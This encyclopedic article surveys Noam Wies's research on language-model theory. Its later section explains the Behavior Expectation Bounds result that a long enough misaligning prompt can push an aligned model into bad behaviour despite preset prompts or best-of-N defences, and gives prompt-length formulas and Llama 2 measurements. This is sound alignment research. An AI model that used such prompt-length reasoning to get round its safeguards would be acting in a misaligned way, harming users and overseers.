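# Noam Wies: doctoral research on language model theory at the Hebrew University, and later work

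## Wies's doctoral path and the research group in Jerusalem

Noam Wies is an Israeli computer scientist who works on the theory of language models, programs that assign probabilities to text and generate text by sampling from those probabilities. Wies trained in Amnon Shashua's research group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and later co-founded the AI company doubleAI (AA-I Technologies). Wies wrote most of his or her papers with Shashua and Yoav Levine, another of Shashua's students. The earlier papers on language models are about what the models' neural networks can compute and learn. From 2023 the group also studied how far anyone can control the finished model.

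The work matters to AI alignment because of that later question. Alignment is the effort to change a model so that wanted behaviour becomes more likely and unwanted behaviour less likely. Developers mostly check it by trying many prompts and counting the bad answers, which doesn't show how the model responds to prompts nobody tried. In 2023 Yotam Wolf, Wies and co-authors built a mathematical framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, for proving what prompts can do to an aligned model. Such a proof can cover untried prompts if its assumptions hold for real models.

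The Ynetnews article *Amnon Shashua's new AI startup on track to become a unicorn* calls Wies "Dr." and lists Wies among Shashua's former doctoral students. Levine's thesis was also written under Shashua. *Theoretical Insights on the Application of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) covers many-body quantum physics and natural language processing, and the joint papers range across the same two fields.

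Shashua has run companies alongside the university group for decades, most famously the driver-assistance firm Mobileye, and several students went to work at them. Levine and Or Sharir, another student, were scientists at AI21 Labs, a language-model company that Shashua co-founded. Wies went to OrCam, another of Shashua's companies. *Amnon Shashua's AA-I unveils new approach to AI* (Globes, December 2024) describes Wies as "formerly an algorithm specialist" there.

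### OrCam and the speech-recognition paper

Shashua founded OrCam with Ziv Aviram to make devices for blind and visually impaired people, according to the Hebrew University's *OrCam Develops Devices to Assist the Blind and Visually Impaired*. OrCam's best-known product clips onto glasses and reads printed text aloud. CTech's *OrCam Unveils Wearable Personal Assistant, New Technologies for People With Disabilities* describes another OrCam device, which works with a standard hearing aid to help its wearer follow a conversation in a loud room.

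One research paper by Wies has a visible link to OrCam. *Align With Purpose* (Segev, Alroy and colleagues, 2023) lists orcam.com contact addresses, and Wies is fourth of its eleven authors. The paper is about speech recognition, and "alignment" in its title means matching stretches of audio to letters of text, not AI alignment. Four months before it appeared, Wies was still publishing under the Hebrew University's name, so the job and the doctoral research may well have overlapped.

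The paper corrects a weakness in Connectionist Temporal Classification (CTC), a standard training method. A CTC network cuts the audio into short time steps and, at each step, gives probabilities for every letter and for a "blank". The system then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so many different step-by-step sequences yield the same word. "Cat" can come out early in the recording or several steps late. CTC training raises the total probability of all the sequences that give the right text, without distinguishing among them. A correct transcription therefore scores equally well whether it comes out early or late, which is a problem for a device that has to respond while someone is talking.

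Segev and colleagues first train the network in the usual way for a while. Then they sample a few sequences from it and edit each one into a slightly better version. For speed, they do this by shifting the letters one step earlier from a random point. They add a penalty whenever the network fails to give the edited version a higher probability than the original by a set margin.

The method cut delay by up to 590 milliseconds in a network trained on 35,000 hours of audio, but the word error rate rose from 2.72% to 3.28%, or about a fifth more errors. The tradeoff was better with 280,000 hours of training audio. The delay relative to a non-streaming version of the network fell from 249 to 50 milliseconds, while the error rate rose only from 2.6% to 2.71%. Segev and colleagues also used the method to reduce word errors directly. The largest relative reduction was 4.5%, on the harder of two test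 sets, compared with about 2% on the easier one. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### Co-authors and who led what

Shashua is the senior author on nearly all of these papers, and Levine is a co-author on the theory papers from 2019 onward. Wolf joined in 2023. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work and the last is usually the supervisor, so the order gives a rough idea of who led. Wies's first-author papers include two with Levine and Shashua: *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, about training a model on the steps toward an answer, and *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023). Wolf is first author on the alignment papers and Wies is second. For 2024, the computer-science publication index rankdblp lists two papers in that order, one of them at the International Conference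 on Machine Learning.

### The ideas behind the language papers

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

To write, the program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

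Nearly all current language models compute these probabilities with a transformer, a neural network design that *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* (Bhattamishra, 2026) calls "the backbone of modern large language models". A transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each position in the text. Its central operation, self-attention, lets the vector at one position take in information from the others. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. In "the cup fell because it was wet", most of the weight at "it" might go to "cup".

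A transformer is a stack of many layers, each of which applies self-attention and then processes each position's vector separately. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the vectors. In the usual design, the number of learned parameters, or weights, grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width, so doubling the depth doubles the size of the network while doubling the width roughly quadruples it. With a fixed number of parameters, a deeper network therefore has to be narrower.

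Theorists ask two questions about such a network. The first is about expressivity, which Bhattamishra defines as whether, and how efficiently, a design can represent a target function. The second is whether training will find that function from examples, which may never happen even if the network can represent it.

The usual standard for learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner meets this standard if, for any error level ε and failure probability δ, some finite number of random examples is enough for it to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with error at most ε. Theorists also want the number of examples and the computing time to stay manageable as the problem grows.

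Suppose, for instance, that the learner has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and picks any rule that fits all the examples. Then 231 examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. A rule that errs more than 5% of the time has a chance below 0.95²³¹, or about 7 in a million, of fitting all of them, so even with a thousand such rules, the chance that any of them fits is less than 1%.

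In in-context learning, examples in the prompt change how a large language model handles a task without changing the network's weights. For instance, if a user supplies three film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", followed by an unmarked fourth, the model will often mark the fourth correctly. In 2023, Wies and colleagues analyzed in-context learning within a PAC framework.

### The 2019 quantum paper

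Wies's first paper with Levine and Shashua, *Deep autoregressive models for the efficient variational simulation of many-body quantum systems* (2019), is about physics. Sharir, Levine, Wies and Shashua, in Jerusalem, worked with the physicist Giuseppe Carleo of the Flatiron Institute in New York to compute ground states, the lowest-energy states of systems of many interacting quantum particles.

The particles in their examples are spins on a square grid, and a measurement finds each spin either up or down. A wave function gives every configuration of the grid a complex number, called its amplitude, whose squared magnitude is the probability of finding the system in that configuration. A 12-by-12 grid has 2¹⁴⁴ configurations, about 2 × 10⁴³, which is too many to list with their amplitudes. In 2017 Carleo and Matthias Troyer had proposed using instead a neural network that takes in a configuration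 and returns its amplitude. To find the ground state, a program samples configurations according to their probabilities, estimates the average energy from the sample, adjusts the network to lower that energy, and repeats.

Sampling was the weak point. Researchers used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some configuration, proposes a small change such as flipping one spin, and accepts or rejects it according to how the probability changes. Each sample closely resembles the one before, so getting two nearly independent samples takes many steps, each with its own pass through the network. With a deep network, that requires too much computation. The chain can also get stuck in one region of configurations and miss another that is equally likely.

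Sharir and colleagues removed the chain by building the network the way a language model is built. They put the spins in a fixed order and wrote the wave function as a product of conditional wave functions:

Ψ(s₁, …, s_N) = ψ₁(s₁) · ψ₂(s₂ | s₁) · … · ψ_N(s_N | s₁, …, s_N₋₁)

For each factor, the squared magnitudes over the possible values of its own spin add up to one. The probabilities of all the configurations therefore add up to one as well, because summing over the last spin replaces its factor with one, and the same step then works for each earlier spin in turn. Sampling is also simple, because the program can draw the first spin and then each later spin given the ones before it. Every sample is exact and independent of the others, and with stored intermediate results, drawing a full configuration takes about as much computation as one pass through the network. Language models produce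 sentences in the same way, although this network was convolutional, a design from image processing, and had no self-attention.

The clearest demonstration uses the transverse-field Ising model, a standard model of a magnet in which neighbouring spins tend to line up while a sideways field disturbs them. When the field is weak, the ground state is an even mixture of "mostly up" and "mostly down", so the average magnetisation is zero. Sharir and colleagues trained a network on a 12-by-12 grid, then sampled from it both with Markov chains and directly. The Markov chains stayed in whichever orientation they started from and gave a magnetisation of about 0.78 per spin, while direct sampling produced both orientations equally often and gave a value close to zero. On a 21-by-21 grid, training with direct samples was much faster and reached a lower energy than training with Markov chains, which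 they stopped after 100 hours.

Their main accuracy result is for the antiferromagnetic Heisenberg model, a harder problem in which neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. On a 10-by-10 grid, the best earlier method of the same general kind, a tensor network, had a relative energy error of 8.7 parts in 100,000. Sharir and colleagues reported an error of 3.5 parts in 100,000, but the energies in their table give a figure closer to 4.6, still about half the earlier error. Their network was also more accurate than the tensor network on a 16-by-16 grid.

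For each experiment the authors tried several training settings and reported the best result. This is less of a concern here than in most machine-learning papers because no trial state can have an average energy below the true minimum, so a lower energy is a better result, apart from sampling noise. A larger reservation is that both magnets are test problems for which another simulation method, quantum Monte Carlo, already supplies accurate energies. The paper therefore shows that the method works but adds little to what physicists knew about the magnets. *Physical Review Letters* published it in January 2020, and later work on neural networks for quantum simulation cites it, including *Scalable variational Monte Carlo with graph neural ansatz* (2020).

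### From entanglement to dependence between inputs

Sharir and colleagues had a theoretical reason to want deep networks. They cite an earlier paper by Levine, Sharir, Nadav Cohen and Shashua, *Quantum entanglement in deep learning architectures*, for the result that convolutional networks can represent highly entangled states. In these states, the entanglement between a block of particles and the rest grows with the number of particles in the block, while many simpler methods can only handle entanglement that grows with the length of the block's edge. Early numerical studies had used shallow networks, partly because sampling from deep ones took too much computation. Direct sampling let the group train a network with 20 layers and about a million parameters.

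Entanglement between two groups of particles, A and B, is a form of dependence that can be worked out with an ordinary matrix. The matrix has a row for every configuration of A, a column for every configuration of B, and the amplitude of each combination as its entries. If the whole matrix is a function of A times a function of B, the groups are independent and there is no entanglement. If it takes a sum of several such products, the groups depend on each other. The smallest number of products needed is the rank of the matrix, and its logarithm is an upper limit on the entanglement entropy, the usual measure of entanglement. For example, two spins that are either both up or both down, with equal amplitude, need two products, because a single product that allowed both cases would also allow one spin up and the other down. The rank is therefore 2.

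The same calculation works if the numbers are the outputs of a neural network that reads a sentence, rather than quantum amplitudes, with A as the first half of the words and B as the second. The smallest number of products is then the separation rank of the network's function, and a higher value means that the network can model more dependence between the two halves. From 2020, Levine, Wies and their co-authors calculated how large a transformer's separation rank can become as its depth and width grow. The 2019 paper doesn't use the term, but it shares the mathematics of entanglement and some of the same researchers with this later work.

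## 2020 to 2022: what transformers can represent and learn

Levine and Wies used the separation rank in three papers with Shashua and others. Wies also led a fourth paper, on when a network can learn a task that takes several steps.

### Separation rank

For a function f of two groups of inputs, A and B, the separation rank is the smallest R that allows this form:

f(A, B) = g₁(A)·h₁(B) + … + g_R(A)·h_R(B)

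The function x₁·x₂ is a single product, so its rank is 1. The function x₁ + x₂ has rank 2, because it can be written with two terms, as x₁·1 + 1·x₂, but not with one. If x₁ + x₂ were equal to g(x₁)·h(x₂), then g(0)·h(0) would be 0, so g(0) or h(0) would be 0. But if g(0) were 0, the sum would be 0 whenever x₁ is 0, whatever x₂ is, which is false. The same argument rules out h(0) = 0.

Multiplication raises the rank. For example, (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² has rank 3, and in general (x₁ + x₂)ᵏ has rank k + 1. Self-attention multiplies its inputs together, and every further layer multiplies the results again, so the rank can grow quickly. Two functions with different ranks can't be equal, so if one network can compute a function of higher rank than any function a second network can compute, the second network can't copy it.

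### Depth against width

In early 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that, beyond about six layers, a language model's accuracy depended on its number of parameters and hardly at all on its shape. In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020), Levine, Wies and colleagues argued that shape does matter and that its effect depends on the model's size.

To make the calculation possible, they removed three parts of the transformer: the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights; the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors. In the simplified model, the query, key and value are each a linear function of the layer's input. A layer multiplies the three together, so its output is a polynomial of degree 3 in its input, and a stack of L layers gives a polynomial of degree 3ᴸ.

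The rank of the polynomial is at most its number of terms, because each term is a product of powers of single inputs and so has rank 1. The number of terms is roughly the number of different products of 3ᴸ factors that can be formed from d variables, where d is the width. Its logarithm grows about as fast as 3ᴸ when 3ᴸ is much smaller than d, and about as fast as d·L when 3ᴸ is much larger. The change comes at L = log₃(d), where 3ᴸ equals d.

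Levine and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on both sides of this threshold, with the lower bounds holding for almost every setting of the weights:

- When L is below log₃(d), the logarithm of the separation rank grows exponentially with depth but only logarithmically with width. A shallower network would need an absurdly large width to match a deeper one.
- When L is above log₃(d), the logarithm of the rank lies between about ½·d·L and 2·d·L, apart from smaller corrections. Extra depth and extra width now help about equally, and a shallower network that is moderately wider can have the higher rank.

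Depth loses its advantage because self-attention combines inputs so effectively that a few layers reach the limit set by the network's width. The second result is only about rank. Levine and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the shallower, wider network could reproduce the deeper one's function exactly.

They then trained ordinary transformers, with the three missing parts put back, at depths of 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 and 48 layers and sizes from one million to 600 million parameters. At small sizes the extra layers brought no benefit. Past a certain size, the deeper of two networks with equal parameter counts had the lower error. For each pair of neighbouring depths, the researchers estimated the width of the shallower network at this crossover, and the six estimates lie very close to a line (R² = 0.998):

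ln(width) = 5.039 + 0.0555·L

Among the small networks, deeper ones sometimes performed worse than shallow ones, although the theory had predicted only that they would do no better. Levine and colleagues therefore took the line to show the best depth for each network size, and extended it to much larger models.

| Model | Actual depth and width | Best depth and width by the fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
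| GPT-3 Medium (350 million parameters) | 24 layers, 1,024 | 32 layers, 886 |
| GPT-3 13B | 40 layers, 5,140 | 60 layers, 4,200 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 96 layers, 12,288 | 80 layers, 13,500 |
| One trillion parameters | none at the time | 95 layers, 30,100 |

The theorem and the experiment match less closely than the R² suggests. By the theorem, each added layer should triple the width at the crossover, while in the fit it adds less than 6%. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, the threshold is about 8.6 layers by the theorem and about 79 by the fit. The data therefore support the exponential form but not the theorem's constant. The advice on large models rests on the fit alone, which extrapolates from six points, all from networks of at most 600 million parameters, to GPT-3, which is almost 300 times larger, and to a trillion-parameter network, which is about 1,700 times larger. The paper's estimated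 error of about 20% in the best size for a 100-layer network covers only the uncertainty in the two fitted numbers and assumes that the exponential form continues to hold.

### Later evidence on depth

The general claim that a transformer can be too deep for its size has held up well, but the specific rule that the best depth grows with the logarithm of the width has not.

One common practice is to increase depth and width in a fixed proportion. According to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), existing theory couldn't show that this is the best use of computing power. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared this practice with the logarithmic rule. Which rule is better depends on how quickly the error due to limited depth shrinks as layers are added. If it shrinks exponentially, a few more layers reduce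 it a lot, and the logarithmic rule follows. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/L, and the error due to limited width shrinks in proportion to 1/d, the best depth is proportional to width.

They fitted about 200 results from Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind models, and found that the depth part of the error falls as L to the power −1.2 (±0.3) and the width part as d to the power −0.98 (±0.08). Both exponents are close to −1, which favours keeping depth and width in fixed proportion, though the depth estimate is fairly loose. They also measured how much each layer changes the vectors in Pythia, a family of open models. Most middle layers made small changes of similar size, and the changes were smaller in deeper models. They attribute this to many layers making roughly the same noisy estimate, so that the errors average out. If that is right, trained transformers make little use of the repeated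 multiplication that gives depth its advantage in the 2020 theorem, which concerns what the weights could represent rather than what training produces.

The choice between GPT-3's shape and the 80-layer alternative may also matter little in practice. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, put the best ratio of width to depth at about 64, and calculated that any ratio from 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the error that a better model could remove. GPT-3's ratio is 128 and the 80-layer alternative's is 169, so both are within that range. The trillion-parameter design, with a ratio of 317, is well outside it.

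Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *DepthBench*, training networks of about 400 million parameters in seven shapes. One shape, with 32 layers and a width of 896, is almost exactly what the 2020 fit gives for a network of that size. In a standard transformer, it had a loss (prediction error) of 2.782, against 2.759 for a network with 16 layers and a width of 1,216. The difference is small and the training recipes differed from those used in 2020, but the result goes against the fit.

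The result changed when Wang and colleagues altered the residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. One design, called hyper-connections, uses several parallel streams, and another gives each layer direct access to the outputs of all earlier layers. Both kept improving up to 70 layers at the same parameter count. At 1.6 billion parameters, the direct-access design still gained from depth, while hyper-connections showed no clear gain. A design from *Depth Memory* (2026) also improved steadily with depth at that size. Levine and colleagues had found that residual connections make no significant difference to their bounds, so separation rank doesn't explain why these designs matter so much, and the explanation probably has more to do with training.

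In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) report a similar penalty for depth in larger models. At around seven billion parameters, their 64-layer network had a higher loss (2.417) than their 32-layer network (2.298). This is weaker evidence, because they trained each shape only once and give two different parameter counts for the 64-layer network. It also doesn't test the 2020 fit, which predicts a best depth of 54 layers for a model of about this size.

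### Small vocabularies

In 2020, other researchers found that the best ratio of depth to width was about ten times higher for images and mathematics than for language, and attributed this to the kind of data. In *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?*, Wies, Levine and colleagues (2021) proposed that the cause was vocabulary size.

Before the first layer, a transformer looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. If there are only 257 possible tokens, the table holds 257 vectors, and these can point in at most 257 independent directions, however long they are. The number of independent directions is the embedding rank, r. Wies and colleagues proved that the logarithm of the separation rank grows no faster than

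L · min(r, d)

apart from logarithmic factors. Once the width d exceeds r, making the network wider doesn't raise this limit, but adding a layer does. A small vocabulary therefore favours spending parameters on depth. They also proved that the limit is tight, although for a model with a vocabulary the proof assumes an infinitely long input.

To separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of the kind of data, the researchers ran the experiment on text, comparing networks of 24 and 48 layers with vocabularies of 257, 500 and 2,000 tokens. The smaller the vocabulary, the sooner the deeper network overtook the shallower one, and this happened when the shallower network's width was around the vocabulary size. A small vocabulary also splits text into shorter pieces, so the model gets less text in each input, which could have caused the effect. To rule this out, the researchers kept the 2,000-token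 vocabulary and restricted the embedding rank to 500. The deeper network then overtook the shallower one at a width of 504, almost exactly the width the theory predicts.

Wies and colleagues also estimated how many parameters two well-known language models wasted. One of them, ALBERT, has a width of 4,096 but an embedding rank of only 128, to save space. A 12-layer test network of about 70 million parameters, with a similarly low ratio of rank to width, performed as well as an ordinary network 25% smaller. The estimate that ALBERT wastes 25% of its parameters is extrapolated from this smaller, different model.

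The estimate for Google's T5-11B is about 45%. The model's bottleneck is inside the layers, where the attention vectors have a combined length of about 16,000 but must pass through a width of about 1,000 between layers. This estimate also comes from much smaller networks, with 30 to 70 million parameters. Google's later version, T5.1.1, raised the width to about 4,000 and removed the mismatch.

Most language models don't have the vocabulary problem, because their vocabularies, at tens of thousands of tokens, are larger than their widths. It is more serious in some other models, such as the protein model ESM-1b, which has a width of 1,280 and a vocabulary of 33.

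### Text in the same training example

Developers cut a training corpus into separate examples. In *The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning* (2021), a paper for ICLR 2022, Levine, Wies and colleagues showed that a model can represent stronger dependence between two sentences if they appear in the same example, because self-attention then combines them directly. Otherwise the first sentence can affect the processing of the second only through the change it made to the weights, which is scaled by the learning rate, a number such as 0.0001. Terms that involve the first sentence many times contain high powers of this number and become negligible. At common learning rates, separating the sentences lowers the upper bound on the dependence a model can represent by as much as removing about four to six layers would. To use the effect, the researchers searched Wikipedia for similar sentences and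 grouped them in training examples. After 200,000 steps of normal training, models with 345 million parameters answered fewer than 50 of 20,000 factual questions correctly; 20,000 further steps with the grouped sentences raised this to roughly 250, still just over 1%. A second experiment, which isolates the cause better, used tests of sentence similarity. Models trained with related sentences in the same example scored 61.0 on average, against 58.8 when the same sentences were in the same batch but in separate examples.

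### Learning with intermediate steps

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, posted in 2022 and presented at ICLR 2023, Wies and colleagues turned from what a network can represent to what it can learn. They studied whether an otherwise unlearnable task can become learnable with intermediate supervision, which means training on the results of the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

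Their worked example is parity. The input is a string of bits, and the task is to determine whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose the string is 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 and the hidden positions are 1, 3, 4 and 6. The bits there are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is "odd".

The learner sees only strings and answers. Changing any one of the four bits flips the answer, so a rule based on three of the four correct positions is right only half the time, the same as guessing. The learner therefore can't use its accuracy to tell that it is getting closer to the right positions. The number of possible sets of hidden positions grows from 70 with 8 bits to about 600 million with 32 bits.

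With intermediate supervision, each training string continues with the results of three steps:

1. Positions 1 and 3 hold 1 and 1, an even number of 1s, so the result is 0.
2. Positions 4 and 6 hold 1 and 0, an odd number, so the result is 1.
3. The two results are 0 and 1, an odd number, so the final result is 1, meaning "odd".

Each step now depends on only two earlier symbols. If s is their sum, the simple formula 2s² − 4s + 1 equals +1 when s is even and −1 when s is odd. Wies and colleagues extended an existing guarantee for recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Under this guarantee, the amount of training grows exponentially with the number of symbols on which a step depends, but only polynomially with the length of the sequence. Splitting the task keeps the number of symbols per step at two, however long the string is.

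During training, the network receives the correct results of earlier steps, but in use it has to rely on its own results. The researchers showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. With 16 hidden positions there are 15 steps, so a 0.1% error rate at each step gives an overall error rate of at most 1.5%.

The same argument covers any yes-or-no function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. A circuit with a manageable number of logic gates can compute such a function, and the output of each gate can serve as a step. The main theorem is that there are problems of this kind, with inputs of size d, for which both of the following hold:

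- With the results of the steps, a simple recurrent network can reach any error rate ε above zero after a number of training updates that is polynomial in d and 1/ε.
- Without them, every polynomial-time learning algorithm has an error rate above ½ − ε for any constant ε, so it does essentially no better than guessing.

The negative half needs one of two unproved assumptions. The first, standard in cryptography, is that some functions are easy to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. An efficient learner that could predict such a function from examples would break the encryption. The second is an assumption from complexity theory that Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz used in 2016.

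Parity can't play this role, because an ordinary algorithm can find the hidden positions quickly by solving linear equations. The negative result for parity applies more narrowly, to neural networks trained by full gradient descent, which uses all the data for each update. Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors showed that the more common stochastic version, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parities from specially constructed starting weights.

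The positive result is also limited, since it is proved for a recurrent network in which training changes only one weight matrix. Wies and colleagues tested a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model, on parity. It easily learned the 32-bit task when trained with the intermediate steps, but had learned nothing after more than two million updates without them.

The work gave a theoretical reason for training models on worked solutions, which practitioners were already doing. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment by Maxwell Nye and others in which a language model's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers rose from about 35% to over 99% when its training included the intermediate calculations. Such training is close to the setting of the theorem, but someone has to supply the correct result of every step, and for a hard problem that may require already knowing how to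 solve it. Developers of more recent reasoning models often reward only the final answer and let the model come up with the steps. The theorem doesn't cover that kind of training, and Wies and colleagues left open whether a few labelled steps would be enough.

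## 2023 to 2024: learning from prompts and the limits of alignment

In-context learning relies on the prompt alone and, unlike training on worked steps, does not change a model's weights. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, a NeurIPS 2023 paper, Wies and colleagues asked why it works, since a prompt made of examples joined together looks little like the text a model trains on. A month after posting the paper, the group used an idea from it to prove a theorem about alignment.

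### The prompt as evidence about a task

Wies and colleagues treat the training text as a mixture of hidden tasks. They assume a source that selects a task at random, with fixed prior probabilities, and then generates text according to that task. The model is trained on the text without labels showing which task produced it.

For a model that has learned this mixture, a prompt is evidence about the task. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each task after the prompt is proportional to

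(prior probability of the task) × (probability of the prompt under the task)

The examples in a prompt are independent, so their effects multiply. Suppose the right task starts with a weight of 1%, one other task has the remaining 99%, and each example is three times as probable under the right task as under the other. After eight examples, the right task's weight is 98.5%.

The main theorem is a PAC guarantee. With enough training text and enough examples in the prompt, the model's error rate is, with high probability, within ε of the lowest possible for the task. Both amounts grow only polynomially as the requirements tighten. An earlier analysis by Sang Michael Xie and others covered one special kind of mixture and assumed perfect training and an unlimited number of examples.

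The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Training brings every next-token probability close to its true value.
- Within a task, the text before a line break and the text after it are nearly independent. The product of their separate probabilities is between c₁ and 1/c₁ times their joint probability, where c₁ is at most 1.
- Every token has a probability above some c₂ in every context, so an odd-looking prompt never has probability zero.
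- Every task has a prior probability above some c₃.
- The tasks differ enough from one another, and the right answer is more probable than any other by at least 4(1 − c₁²).

These assumptions are stricter than "mild", the word Wies and colleagues use for them. A lead in probability can't exceed 1, so c₁ must be at least 0.87 for every pair of texts. The tasks must also differ greatly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ is below 1/50,000, so the theorem covers only tasks for which an average example is more than 50,000 times as probable under the right task as under any other. The lemma behind the theorem requires a much larger difference still. The theorem is better read as an explanation of how in-context learning could work than as a forecast of how many examples a real model needs.

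The proof also holds for prompts with randomly flipped labels. Film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative" show the model that the task is to judge reviews, even if half the labels are wrong. The model learned how to do that task in training, so the prompt identifies the task more than it teaches it. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment by Sewon Min and others in which random labels barely affected in-context learning.

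This account can't cover tasks missing from the training text. Wies and colleagues list that case as an open question, since models do learn some new tasks from prompts. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares trained models with two ideal Bayesian predictors. One assumes each prompt comes from a task seen in training, as in the theorem. The other assumes it comes from the wider distribution behind those tasks, so it can handle new ones.

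### An aligned model as a mixture

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hidden tasks with good and bad behaviour and introduced Behavior Expectation Bounds (BEB). Wolf and Wies contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at ICML in 2024.

The framework starts with a score B for one kind of behaviour, such as politeness or honesty. Each sentence gets a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and a model's score is the average over the sentences it produces. Wolf and colleagues then write the model's distribution P over texts as a mixture:

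P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component and P₊ the well-behaved one. Three numbers describe the mixture:

- α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. In a well-aligned model it is tiny.
- β measures how easy it is to tell the components apart. In text typical of P₋, each further sentence raises the logarithm of P₋/P₊ by more than β on average.
- γ is a negative number that limits how well P₋ can behave. Its average score is at most γ, whatever the prompt.

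The first theorem is that, for any α above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. The proof is Bayesian updating again. After a prompt s of n sentences, P₋ has a new weight w, given by

w / (1 − w) = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

For text typical of P₋, the logarithm of the last ratio averages more than βn. At least one text must do as well as the average, and for that text

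w / (1 − w) ≥ α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

The right-hand side grows without limit, so w approaches 1 however small α is. The model's score is a weighted average of the two components' scores. Both are between −1 and +1, so the model's score differs from the score of P₋ by at most 2(1 − w). Solving for n gives a length that is always enough.

As an idealised case, take α = 0.001 and β = 2, and let the logarithm rise by exactly 2 with each sentence:

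| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the unwanted component |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.99 |

Better training helps only modestly, because the prompt length depends on the logarithm of α. Cutting α a thousandfold, to one in a million, adds about three and a half sentences.

The other three theorems extend the result to common defences. The second covers a preset prompt of *m* sentences that tells the model to behave well. The third covers a conversation in which the model gives *n* replies, each *a* sentences long. The fourth covers best-of-*N* sampling, in which the system generates *N* answers and returns the one with the best score. The second and third theorems need extra assumptions and hold with probability 1 − *δ*. In these two, *β*′ is an upper limit on how fast well-behaved text separates the components, and *σ* measures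 how much the separation varies.

| Theorem | Prompt length that is enough, in sentences |
| --- | --- |
| 1. No defence | (1/β)·(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) |
| 2. Preset prompt | the same, plus (β′/β)·m + (σ/β)·√(m/δ) + 1 |
| 3. Conversation | the same as 1, plus n·((β′/β)·a + (σ/β)·√(na/δ) + 1) |
| 4. Best of N | the same as 1, plus (1/β)·ln N |

The extra length in a conversation comes from the model's own replies. A refusal is well-behaved text, so it counts as evidence for P₊ that the user has to outweigh. Best-of-N sampling adds little length. In the idealised case, choosing among 1,000 answers adds three and a half sentences, the same as the thousandfold cut in α.

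The theorems prove that none of these defences rules out a successful prompt. Their formulas give lengths that are enough, but a much shorter prompt might also work, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The formulas therefore don't establish their somewhat reassuring claims that a better-aligned model requires a longer prompt and that a preset prompt forces the attacker to write more.

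### Measurements on LLaMA models

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the researchers used stand-ins. For P₊ they used Llama 2 13B chat, an open Meta model that had already gone through alignment training, and for P₋ they used a copy they had trained to show the unwanted behaviour. For "agreeableness", one of the traits in a public set of test statements, they estimated β at about 20, β′ at about 30 and σ² at about 50. Across their experiments β ranged from 5 to 20 and ln(1/α) from 18 to 30, so α was roughly between one in 10 trillion and one in 70 million.

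They then gave the chat model longer and longer misaligning prompts and classified its answers by hand. The theory predicts that good answers become rare once the prompt reaches around ln(1/α)/β sentences, which they estimated to be 3. Good answers did become rare at about that length. A standard preset prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

The agreement is encouraging but not a strict test, because the estimate of 3 isn't independent of the behaviour it predicts. It comes from a line fitted to the same model's drift toward the stand-in over the first three sentences. The main results also concern two mild or political traits, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, not behaviour such as helping with weapons.

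Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of alignment training, rewards a model for answers that people prefer. For the version of Llama 2 13B without RLHF, β was only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value in the same kind of measurement. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also separates it more sharply from good behaviour, which makes it easier for a prompt to bring out. The prompts for the two versions had different formats, which could explain part of the difference in β, and the version without RLHF still gave bad answers sooner.

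### Objections to the theorem

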